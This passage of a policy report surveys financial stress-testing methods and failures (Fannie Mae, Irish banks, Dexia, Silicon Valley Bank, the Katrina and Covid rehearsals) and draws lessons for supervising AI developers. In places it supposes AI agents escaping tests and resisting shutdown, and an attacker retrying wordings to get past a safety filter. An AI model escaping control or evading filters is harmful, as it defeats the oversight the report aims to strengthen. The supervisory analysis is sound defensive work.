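Suppose, for example, that the risk of an incident was 0.1 per cent a year for nine years and 90 per cent in the tenth. The chance of ten years without an incident would still be 9.9 per cent, so a clean record would not rule out this pattern at the usual 5 per cent level. If nothing links one year's risk to the next, the upper bound for the tenth year is 95 per cent, the same as if only that year had been observed, and there is no bound for the eleventh.

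To say anything about next year, the supervisor has to assume how the risk changes. If the risk doubles every year because models become more capable, ten clean years give an upper bound of 95 per cent for the eleventh. If it halves every year because safeguards improve, the same ten years give an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent. (Strictly, "risk" here means the hazard, −ln(1 − p), which is almost equal to the probability p when p is small.) The two results differ by a factor of more than 600 only because the assumptions differ. The clean record can't show which assumption is right, but tests of models and measurements of how fast AI is improving may help a supervisor choose between them.

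Banks had this problem before 2008, although they had far more data. They relied on value at risk, an estimate of the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, usually 1 per cent of the time. *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti, 2017) cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the average bank's losses never exceeded this estimate between December 2003 and April 2007, but exceeded it six times between June 2007 and March 2008. Anyone who judged the estimates by the earlier period alone would have thought them too cautious.

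### Searching for the worst plausible case

Researchers have tried several ways of making invented scenarios less arbitrary. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) replaces hand-picked scenarios with a search. The tester sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer finds the scenario within that limit that would cost a bank the most.

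They measure implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r is the list of values in the scenario, such as interest rates and exchange rates, and μ is the list of their expected values. C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable usually varies and how the variables move together. With one variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. With several, D also depends on whether the variables move together as they usually do. Suppose unemployment and loan defaults have a correlation of 0.8. A scenario in which both rise by two standard deviations has a distance of 2.1. If unemployment rises by two standard deviations and defaults fall by two, the distance is 6.3, so the scenario is much less plausible.

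Breuer and colleagues tested the method on a model of €1 million in Swiss franc loans to 100 borrowers in the euro area. A 3 per cent fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42, barely reduced the bank's expected profit, from €16,001 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required for the loans. The loss came from a sharp rise in the franc, which made the debts larger in euros and caused more borrowers to default.

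The worst case also depended on the size of the shock. When the researchers limited the distance to 2, the worst case was a weaker franc, because it slightly reduced the bank's income in euros. When they raised the limit to 4, it was a stronger franc. A tester who tried only moderate shocks would therefore have missed the danger of a stronger franc.

The method can find combinations of events that have never happened, but the tester must list the variables and use past data to estimate how they behave. Budnik's *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios* describes a similar search across the euro area's banks, for which such data exist. For an AI developer, the variables might include stolen passwords, absent engineers and failed alarms, and nobody has a covariance matrix for these.

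A supervisor of AI developers could still use a systematic search. If a company relies on ten safeguards, there are 45 pairs that could fail together, and testers could examine all of them. Counting failures is a crude substitute for the distance, because it treats every pair as equally plausible even though some pairs may share a weakness that makes them more likely to fail together. But it would keep testers from examining only the pairs they happened to think of.

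### Networks of judgements

Rebonato distrusts the correlations that such a search depends on. He argues that relationships between prices change radically in a crisis and that each crisis develops in its own way, so one could learn little from past data about a break-up of the euro. In *A Bayesian Approach to Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis* (2010), he proposes instead that risk managers supply their own probabilities and connect them through a simple causal structure.

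The structure is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The risk manager estimates each event's probability given its direct causes. Rebonato thinks people are much better at this than at estimating the probability of the final outcome. Most people would struggle to estimate their chance of going to hospital tomorrow, or of a car hitting them, but they could reasonably guess that someone hit by a car has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of going to hospital.

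A network for the theft of model weights might start with two possible thieves, an outsider and an employee. The figures here are invented:

| | Outsider | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt in a year | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of a successful theft in a year | 1% | 1% |

The yearly probability of theft is 2 per cent, ignoring the small chance that both thieves succeed. If the alarm misses half of all thefts, the probability of an undetected theft is 1 per cent. This assumes that the alarm works equally well against both thieves, but an employee may know how to avoid it. If the alarm misses 90 per cent of thefts by employees and still misses half of the others, the probability of an undetected theft rises to 1.4 per cent. Drawing the network makes the assumption visible, so a security engineer with no training in statistics can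 object to it.

Rebonato also recommends varying each input to see how much the answer changes. He finds that only a few inputs matter much in realistic networks, so experts can concentrate on those. But he illustrates this with fairly modest uncertainty, such as a 50 per cent estimate that might really be anywhere from 30 to 65 per cent. The uncertainty could be far greater for a new kind of attack. If three probabilities are multiplied together and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

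The weakest inputs are likely to be those at the start of the network. It may be easy to estimate the chance that an employee who tries to steal the weights will succeed, but someone must also estimate how often employees try. Without that estimate, the network gives only another conditional claim.

Data can help where they exist. Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, use past frequencies for normal markets and personal judgements for exceptional events. Bank Underground's *Bringing together stress testing and capital models* (2015) describes a network for insurers built from correlations already in their capital rules. Gao and colleagues learn the network itself from historical data, partly because they think Rebonato's version captures correlation rather than causation. Their method cannot be used for events that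 have never happened.

### Measures that work across many futures

Robust decision making lets analysts test a plan without agreeing on probabilities. They use a computer model to try the plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan and try again. They aim for a plan that works tolerably well in most of the futures they have considered, even if another plan would be better in the future they think most likely.

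*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method. The agency's 2005 plan did not consider climate change. Analysts tested it in 200 cases and counted it as a failure when costs were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. It failed in nearly 120. The main cause was a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.

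The agency then considered checking supply and demand every five years and correcting the plan when the gap grew too large. This alone reduced the failures to about 30, and adding more recycling and more storage of water from wet years reduced them to 25. The revised plan was clearly less fragile, but these results don't mean that the original plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because nobody had established that the 200 cases were equally likely.

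Lempert and colleagues also applied the method to federal insurance against terrorist attacks, where people disagreed about the chance of a large attack. Of the 17 uncertain inputs in their model, the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners afterwards. The insurance programme saved taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions about both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing.

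A supervisor could compare two ways for an AI developer to stop an agent, an engineer on call and an automatic cut-off. Analysts would vary the time of day, the number of copies running and the rate of false alarms. They might find that the cut-off is better unless it interrupts customers by mistake more than ten times a day. The developer could then measure the false alarm rate, which is much easier than estimating how often agents run out of control.

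The method still requires a model that connects each measure to its results, and people have to choose the range of assumptions and define failure. These choices can decide the outcome. For example, a cut-off will look robust if people include only futures in which the agent obeys it.

### Stories that seem likelier than they are

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, because each detail is another thing that has to be true, but it often makes the story seem more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second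 group gave higher estimates, even though the countries could also suspend relations for many other reasons.

People can mistakenly judge a detailed story likelier than one of its parts. Stress scenarios are especially prone to this error because writers add details to make them convincing. If six independent details each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 26 per cent. A Bayesian network prevents the most obvious mistake because multiplying probabilities can never make the whole story likelier than one of its parts. But a vivid story can still lead people to put inflated estimates into the network.

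The objection is much weaker against a conditional claim. If a company could not stop an agent on a Saturday night, the test has found a weakness even if that scenario is very unlikely. The supervisor should then remove details one at a time. If the company also fails on a Tuesday afternoon, the weakness is much more general than the scenario.

A company may also make the opposite error and dismiss a scenario because every step looks doubtful, while ignoring other ways to reach the same result. If there are twenty independent routes to a theft, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. A reverse stress test helps testers collect as many of these routes as they can.

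Reverse tests also help counter the tendency to imagine whatever happened recently, which Breuer and colleagues warn can hide plausible dangers that have not yet occurred. After the Hugging Face breach, a supervisor would naturally write scenarios about agents that escape from tests. Starting from stolen weights might lead the same supervisor to consider an employee who copies them slowly over several months. But people still have to think of the routes to the outcome, so it would be sensible to include former employees, security researchers and others who are unlikely to share the supervisor's assumptions.

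### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a flood, a criminal may study a company's safeguards before choosing how to misuse its model. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this undermines the standard formula for the risk of an attack, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the harm it would cause. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacker would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong.

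Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or split its budget and cut the deaths from each to 200,000. The table applies these figures under three assumptions about what the attacker can learn beforehand.

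| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting against B is best if the attacker learns nothing. But an attacker who discovers that B would fail will switch to A, which the defender has left unprotected. A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker can learn may prefer to split the budget, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend robust choices like this one, along with spending on resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly after any attack.

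Their argument applies strongly to AI misuse because attackers can often test a model with little effort before they act. Suppose a filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries twenty wordings has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A supervisor should ask how the filter performs against someone who keeps trying, and what the company does after the tenth blocked request.

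Success rates from past attacks can also mislead. In Brown and Cox's invented data, type B attacks succeed more often than type A attacks for both elite attackers (91 per cent against 50) and ordinary ones (10 per cent against 5). Type A still has the higher overall success rate, 46 per cent against 11, because elite attackers nearly always choose it. A defender that takes type A for the greater weakness and strengthens its protection against it may push the most skilled attackers towards the method that works best for them.

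Other analysts defend assigning probabilities to deliberate attacks. In a 2010 article reprinted in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, edited by Abbas, Tambe and von Winterfeldt, Barry Ezell and colleagues argue that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for attacks as much as for accidents. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn and decide. They object to experts who assign a fixed number without doing so. Merrick and Parnell (2011) compare both approaches on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material, treating the attacker's behaviour either as an uncertainty for the defender or as a decision by the attacker.

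A supervisor can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing options under the same set of attacks, since an error in the estimated number of attackers may affect every option equally. Comparison works less well for an absolute standard, such as the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk. An assessor might show that one set of safeguards is better than every alternative in every scenario without knowing whether the remaining risk is small enough.

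## How past stress tests and rehearsals compared with what happened

Real crises followed some past stress tests, so their scenarios can be compared with what happened. Like a case report in medicine, each comparison can show how a test failed but not how often such tests fail.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks could survive the recession. The government had already put tens of billions of dollars into banks that seemed viable in an ordinary check of their condition on a single date, but investors stayed nervous (Feldberg and Metrick, 2021, *Stress Tests and Policy*). That February, supervisors began to examine how much capital the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, would need if the recession became worse than forecasters expected.

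The banks estimated their own losses using ranges the supervisors suggested, and the supervisors checked the estimates and set the final figures. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), which the Federal Reserve published in May, projected that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. This included 9.1 per cent of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the 19 banks had too little common equity and together needed another $185 billion as of the end of 2008, but asset sales, changes to their capital and good earnings in early 2009 had already reduced this to $75 billion.

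The ten banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, reports that the banks raised more capital than the test implied. Only GMAC, a car-finance company now called Ally Financial, had to take government money to fill its gap. Tarullo oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, so he has some stake in the test's reputation, but few people dispute that it helped calm investors.

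The reasons it worked are less clear. Feldberg and Metrick credit the believable estimate of how much capital the banks might need. The Federal Reserve also published results for each bank, which supervisors normally keep secret. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, consider public money critical to the test's credibility, because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately. Investors could therefore believe a bad result without expecting the bank to collapse. Tarullo adds that markets were already becoming more favourable to banks. All of this happened within a few months, so nobody can separate the effect of the test from that of the money behind it.

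The scenario was only partly right. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009 and 10.3 per cent in 2010, but the actual figures were 9.3 and 9.6 per cent. It also assumed that house prices would fall by 22 per cent in 2009, and they fell far less. The banks' survival therefore doesn't prove that they could have withstood the full scenario.

A supervisor of AI developers couldn't make a promise like the Treasury's. The government can give a weak bank capital within weeks, but it can't give a developer a reliable way to stop an agent if nobody has invented one. Feldberg and Metrick warn that publishing a very bad result could start a panic even among banks. If an AI developer failed a test, it would be sensible to work out the remedy, or at least a temporary restriction on the model, before announcing the failure.

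### Tests that gave too little warning

The causes of the best-known failures fall into four groups, and one case belongs to two of them.

| Test | Result | What followed | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002–2008 | Both met the standard in all 24 quarters | Insolvent in September 2008 | Stale model parameters, mild scenario |
| European test, July 2010 | Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed | Ireland asked for a rescue in November 2010 | Mild scenario |
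| European test, July 2011 | Dexia passed easily | Governments broke it up in October 2011 | Wrong risk |
| Silicon Valley Bank's own tests, 2022 | The bank failed repeatedly | It collapsed in March 2023 | Findings not acted on |

### Stale parameters and a mild scenario

A 1992 law created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee American home loans, and required it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. The regulator took almost a decade to build the test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress, plus another 30 per cent to cover failures of management and operations. When the test took effect in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". In 2008 both companies were insolvent, and they eventually received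 $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

The law required the regulator to base the scenario on the worst losses on home loans in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5 per cent of the population. The regulator chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and assumed that house prices would repeat their path in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. House prices in the scenario fell 11 per cent from peak to trough, compared with an actual fall of 18 per cent after 2006. They also rose for the first ten quarters, when a new loan's risk of default is growing.

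The model that predicted defaults from house prices was also out of date. The regulator had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. Frame and colleagues studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, and found four to five times as many defaults during the crisis as the model had forecast. The companies had little capital to absorb an error that large, since the legal minimum was $450 million for every $100 billion of guarantees. If a model forecast losses of $300 million on those guarantees and defaults were 4.5 times the forecast, losses would be $1.35 billion, three times the minimum capital, even if each default cost no more than expected.

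Frame and colleagues then found that the test would have revealed a shortage of capital about a year earlier if the regulator had re-estimated the model every quarter and added information such as credit scores. With the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, the test would have revealed the shortage by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue, though this result relies on hindsight. Frame and colleagues do not treat the mild scenario as proof that the test was flawed, since a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved. The regulator's failure to update the model is much harder to excuse, because new data on loans were arriving all the time.

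One likely reason for the delay was that the law required the regulator to disclose the whole model. The regulator had printed every parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so any important change would have required a cumbersome public process. The Federal Reserve's new practice of inviting comment on material changes could cause similar delays.

The test also assumed that the companies would do no new business, so it covered only the loans they already had. But loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. A supervisor could easily repeat this mistake by testing the safeguards on an AI developer's current model a month before the developer releases a stronger one. To avoid this, the supervisor could ask for the next model's expected abilities and release date and include them in the scenario.

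The Irish case is a simpler example of a mild scenario. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, which together needed €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. By the end of November, Ireland had agreed an €85 billion rescue programme with European governments and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks.

The supervisors had assumed losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amount that banks planned to keep until repayment. They had also underestimated losses on Irish property loans. In March 2011 the Central Bank of Ireland published a much harsher test, with outside specialists estimating the loan losses. It found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion in additional capital, including €13.3 billion for Allied Irish Banks. Part of the difference between the two tests came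 from worsening conditions over the eight months between them, but much of it came from tougher assumptions about the same loans.

### The wrong risk

Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed the next European test in July 2011 with a post-stress capital ratio of 10.4 per cent, against a pass mark of 5 per cent. Three months later Belgium agreed to buy the bank's Belgian business for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg offered to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's remaining borrowing.

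Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which lenders became unwilling to renew in 2011. The European test measured whether banks would have enough capital to absorb losses, but not whether they could find enough cash if lenders left. A harsher recession in the scenario would have lowered Dexia's capital ratio without directly showing the risk that it would run out of cash.

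Testing for the wrong risk is a greater danger with AI developers than with banks, because AI developers' defences are more specialised than a bank's capital. Their supervisor may therefore find varied, moderately severe scenarios more useful than scenarios that are extreme in a single direction.

### Findings that nobody acted on

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits, most of which were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

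The Federal Reserve's rules gave growing banks a long transition period, so its stress tests would not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank until 2024. Testing the bank earlier might not have helped much. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, interest rates fell almost to zero, so the bank's bonds would have gained value.

Silicon Valley Bank's own tests were more informative. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the collapse, led by Michael Barr, the bank repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis. Managers planned some new sources of funding but also switched to less cautious assumptions, which made the results look better. Supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review blames the bank's managers first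 but also concludes that supervisors underestimated the danger and did too little to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

Of these cases, this one should most worry anyone who proposes stress tests for AI developers. The Federal Reserve had access to the bank's internal documents and legal power over it, and the bank still failed with its problems already documented. If a drill reveals a three-hour delay in stopping an agent, there needs to be a deadline for fixing it, a named person responsible and a consequence for missing the deadline. Any change to the test's assumptions after a failure should also require the supervisor's approval. Otherwise the developer could redefine a successful shutdown as one that stops most copies of the agent.

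### Rehearsals before Katrina and Covid-19

Bank stress tests are mostly calculations. In a rehearsal, officials act out their response as organisers reveal a crisis step by step, so rehearsals are closer to the shutdown drills that Hughes proposes for AI developers. In *Stress Testing Governance*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo studies how American agencies use both methods. He describes two rehearsals whose scenarios closely resembled disasters that happened shortly afterwards.

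In the late 1990s Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for an exercise about a catastrophic hurricane. FEMA delayed it for more than five years and cut several of the planned scenarios. In 2004 about 300 officials worked through a hypothetical storm that flooded hospitals, killed thousands of people and trapped hundreds of thousands more.

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans the next year. FEMA was slow to send rescuers and supplies, turned away lorries of bottled water that Walmart had donated, and kept firefighters waiting in hotels for days. It had no detailed plan for responding to a hurricane. Many of the key decision-makers had not attended the exercise, and its final report came too late for agencies to make meaningful changes. The scenario was relevant and severe, so the choice of scenario does not explain this failure.

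The pandemic exercise, called Crimson Contagion, was larger. The Department of Health and Human Services ran it over eight months in 2019, with 12 federal agencies, 12 states, 96 local authorities, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. In the scenario, a new virus infected 110 million Americans. A draft report from October 2019 described shortages of ventilators, needles and other supplies, which the country then faced in 2020. But the organisers did not examine whether laboratories could expand testing quickly, and the slow expansion of testing became one of the worst early failures of the American response to Covid-19.

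The draft report came only a few months before the pandemic, so officials had little time to buy ventilators. Van Loo argues that they could still have taken some cheap steps, such as preparing a faster way to approve laboratories for testing. The department kept the findings private until someone leaked the draft to the press, and Van Loo found no evidence that it ever produced a final version.

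He thinks both exercises had similar design weaknesses. No law required the agencies to hold them, so the agencies could postpone them or send junior staff. They kept the results from the public and did not grade anyone's performance, which protected reputations but reduced the pressure to change. In both scenarios the organisers also fixed the amount of harm in advance. The same number of people fell ill however officials responded, so nobody learned how many lives a better decision would have saved.

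A supervisor of AI developers could correct this last weakness fairly easily. In a scenario about attacks on hospitals, another hospital could lose its computers every 20 minutes until staff cut off the attacker's account. Six hospitals would lose their computers if the team took two hours, compared with only one if it took 20 minutes. The rate would be invented, but it would give staff and executives a reason to care about the delay.

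Van Loo wants Congress to make important rehearsals compulsory and to involve outsiders in designing and judging them. He presents his proposals as working hypotheses, because there is little direct evidence that rehearsals make whole organisations safer. The evidence is strongest for individuals, such as pilots and student nurses, who perform better after practising emergencies in simulators. An engineer who has practised revoking an agent's access will probably also do it faster, but that doesn't mean the company's executives will let the engineer do it at once.

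### Rehearsals of AI incidents

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do without operating real systems. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working on how to share information and coordinate their response to a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system.

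A second exercise tested a draft playbook for working together during such an incident, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* sets out the aims of both exercises, which included finding weaknesses in government and company response plans, but it records no response times or individual failures. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025, so the exercises led to a usable document, which FEMA did not have when Katrina arrived. However, the playbook covers voluntary cooperation and gives no one the power to make a company act.

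Later exercises have imagined more capable AI. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games, which it describes in *Infinite Potential*. Participants, including former federal officials, played government policymakers. In the scenario, China used online influence campaigns to exploit Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Participants struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond, and found serious gaps in coordination between federal and state officials. RAND recommends giving the government a better view of frontier AI development and writing response playbooks in advance.

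These games are decent evidence that experienced officials would not know whom to call or what authority they had, but poor evidence about how the public would behave. Players concluded that hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, though the game had no real public to persuade. A supervisor should therefore look for other evidence about how people outside a rehearsal would behave.

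AI companies hold private rehearsals too. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarises an Axios report of October 2026, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies discussing what might follow a major cyberattack. Their scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through different scenarios, but gave no results. Much of the planning apparently concerns how the public and politicians would react. Such planning is normal for a large company, but it does not help anyone to stop escaped agents. A supervisor could ask for the record of each exercise and check what the company changed afterwards.

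### Why these cases are weak evidence

People study Fannie Mae and Hurricane Katrina because they ended in disaster. Few people write about a bank that passed a stress test and then had an ordinary year, or about an agency that fixed a weakness before anything happened. The published cases therefore make stress tests look less reliable than they probably are, though nobody knows by how much.

The record of a stress test and what followed can reveal little about how well the test worked. Suppose 100 firms take a test and ten fail. The ten make repairs and survive, but three of the 90 that passed collapse. If all ten would have collapsed without the repairs, the test prevented ten of 13 collapses. If none would have, it prevented none and missed all three firms that were in danger. The visible record is the same in both cases.

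Hindsight also biases these comparisons. In 2019, virus testing was one of many things the organisers of Crimson Contagion could have asked about, though it is now obvious that they should have. Van Loo acknowledges this bias, and also that existing tests may have prevented something worse.

The pandemic recession is a counterexample, because the scenario was wrong and the banks survived. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario of February 2020 did not mention a pandemic and had unemployment peaking at 10 per cent. Within months, actual unemployment had passed 14 per cent. The large banks stayed sound, partly because of the capital they had built up since 2009 and partly because the government spent heavily to support households and businesses. As in 2009, public money makes it hard to judge the test. Tarullo thinks the annual test had become so routine that the Federal Reserve was slow to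 use it on the crisis under way.

A supervisor of AI developers can avoid part of this problem by repeating tests. Suppose a company takes three hours to stop an agent in a March drill, changes its procedures, and takes 40 minutes in June. The supervisor then knows the company has improved, even if no real agent ever attacks anyone. The second drill should use a different scenario and different staff, because the first team may remember the answers.

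## Supervisory exercises on risks with little history

Bank supervisors have often had to test for risks that had caused few or no large losses. They have tried several substitutes for the missing record, and some worked much better than others. All of these exercises, including the recent ones about AI, tested financial firms rather than AI developers.

### Operational risk

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fires. It ranges from a mistyped payment to Nick Leeson's hidden trades, which cost Barings £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. Of the risks that banks measure, it most resembles the risks at an AI developer, because employees, software and outside attackers cause the losses. A large bank has thousands of small operational losses on record but very few enormous ones.

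Under Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004, a bank could seek permission to calculate its own capital requirement with an "advanced measurement approach". Its model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed in one year out of a thousand, but the rules required only five years of the bank's own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

Banks had to add other evidence. They used records of losses at other banks, though it is hard to say what a fraud at one bank implies for a bank a tenth its size. They asked their own specialists to imagine severe events and estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. They also adjusted the results for changes in the business and its controls, such as high staff turnover or a bad audit.

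A typical model had one probability distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each loss. A computer drew from both to simulate a very large number of years, and the bank took the total that only 0.1 per cent of those years exceeded. When a few giant losses dominate, a shortcut gives roughly the same answer:

Capital ≈ the size that a single loss exceeds with probability 0.001 ÷ λ

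Here λ is the average number of losses per year. A bank with 25 losses above $1 million each year needs to know the size that only one in 25,000 of those losses exceeds, but five years of records contain only about 125.

The specialists' scenarios filled this gap. Suppose the chance that one of these losses exceeds x million dollars is x⁻ᵃ. This is a Pareto distribution, which analysts often use for extreme losses. A smaller value of a makes very large losses more likely. The specialists estimate how often the bank would lose more than $100 million in a single event, and the bank chooses a to match their estimate.

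| Specialists' estimate for a loss above $100 million | Value of a | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 40 years | 1.50 | $0.9 billion |
| Once in 20 years | 1.35 | $1.8 billion |
| Once in 10 years | 1.20 | $4.7 billion |

The bank's own data would barely help it choose between these rows. Even if such losses happened once in 10 years, the bank would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in five years. The specialists also worked for a bank that would save billions if they chose the top row.

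The rules did not specify how much weight to give the scenarios. Some banks fitted distributions to the specialists' answers, while others mixed hypothetical losses with real ones or used scenarios only to check the result. Two banks with similar businesses could therefore have very different capital requirements.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the approach. It had concluded that the models were too complex and banks' practices too varied for anyone to compare the results, and that this had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The final rules of December 2017 replaced the models with a formula based mainly on the size of a bank's business. The formula also has a multiplier for past losses:

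Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

B is the charge based on the size of the business, and L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. If L equals B, the multiplier is 1. If L then doubles, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the requirement rises by about a quarter. In the invented example, changing one workshop answer raised the requirement fivefold. The European Union and Britain fixed the multiplier at 1, so a bank's past losses have no effect on this requirement.

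Banks still hold the workshops because they are a decent way to find weaknesses that are cheap to fix, such as one clerk being able to both approve and send a $100 million payment. A supervisor of AI developers could use scenarios about stolen model weights in the same way, but should be very suspicious of anyone who uses them to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

### Climate change

No modern economy has experienced 3°C of warming or given up fossil fuels quickly, although records of weather and incomes are plentiful. In 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses in three 30-year scenarios. Governments acted early in the first, acted late in the second, and took no further action in the third. For the third scenario, the Bank brought forward damage expected between 2050 and 2080 so that it fell within the 30 years.

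The results, published in May 2022, suggested that climate losses would reduce the firms' annual profits by an average of 10 to 15 per cent. The Bank thought firms could bear this but stressed that the figures were very uncertain, and it did not use them to set capital requirements. Firms' answers varied widely, partly because their models differed. Many firms also knew too little about where their corporate customers' buildings were or how those customers planned to cut emissions.

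The Bank also asked firms how they would respond. Several banks planned to lend less to companies with high emissions. That may be prudent for one bank, but if all of them do it at once, those companies could lose their funding before they have time to change. A supervisor of AI developers could look for similar overlaps, such as several companies planning to call the same small security firm in an emergency.

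The Federal Reserve ran a pilot climate exercise with six of the largest American banks and published the results in May 2024. It attached no capital requirement to the exercise. The banks estimated how a severe hurricane in the Northeast would affect their property loans, and how a move to net zero emissions would affect their loans to companies. Their estimates differed considerably. They reported large gaps in data on buildings, insurance cover and customers' plans, and often relied on outside suppliers to fill them.

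When one bank expects twice the losses of another from the same hypothetical hurricane, a supervisor can't tell whether the first bank's loans are riskier or its model is more pessimistic. The supervisor can also give every bank the same invented set of loans, so that any remaining difference comes from the models. Similarly, a supervisor could send AI developers identical records of a suspicious customer's activity and ask each when it would have closed the account.

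The economic damage from a warmer climate would remain uncertain even with better data about firms. Many central banks take their scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. In November 2024 the network adopted a damage estimate based on *The economic commitment of climate change*, a paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in Nature that April. They compared past weather and incomes in more than 1,600 regions and projected that world income would be 19 per cent lower by mid-century than without climate change. With this estimate, the network's projected loss from physical damage under current policies rose to about 15 per cent of world output by 2050, several times its previous figure.

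In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result. Without it, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 per cent. Another critic argued that the paper had greatly understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions have similar weather and economies, so they aren't independent evidence. Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and adjusted their method, which lowered the projected mid-century loss to 17 per cent. The changes were too large for an ordinary correction, and Nature retracted the paper in December 2025.

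The British and American exercises both finished before the network adopted the estimate, so the retraction does not affect their results. It also does not mean that climate damage is small. In 2023 *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, criticised financial firms' scenarios as far too mild, partly because they left out tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets.

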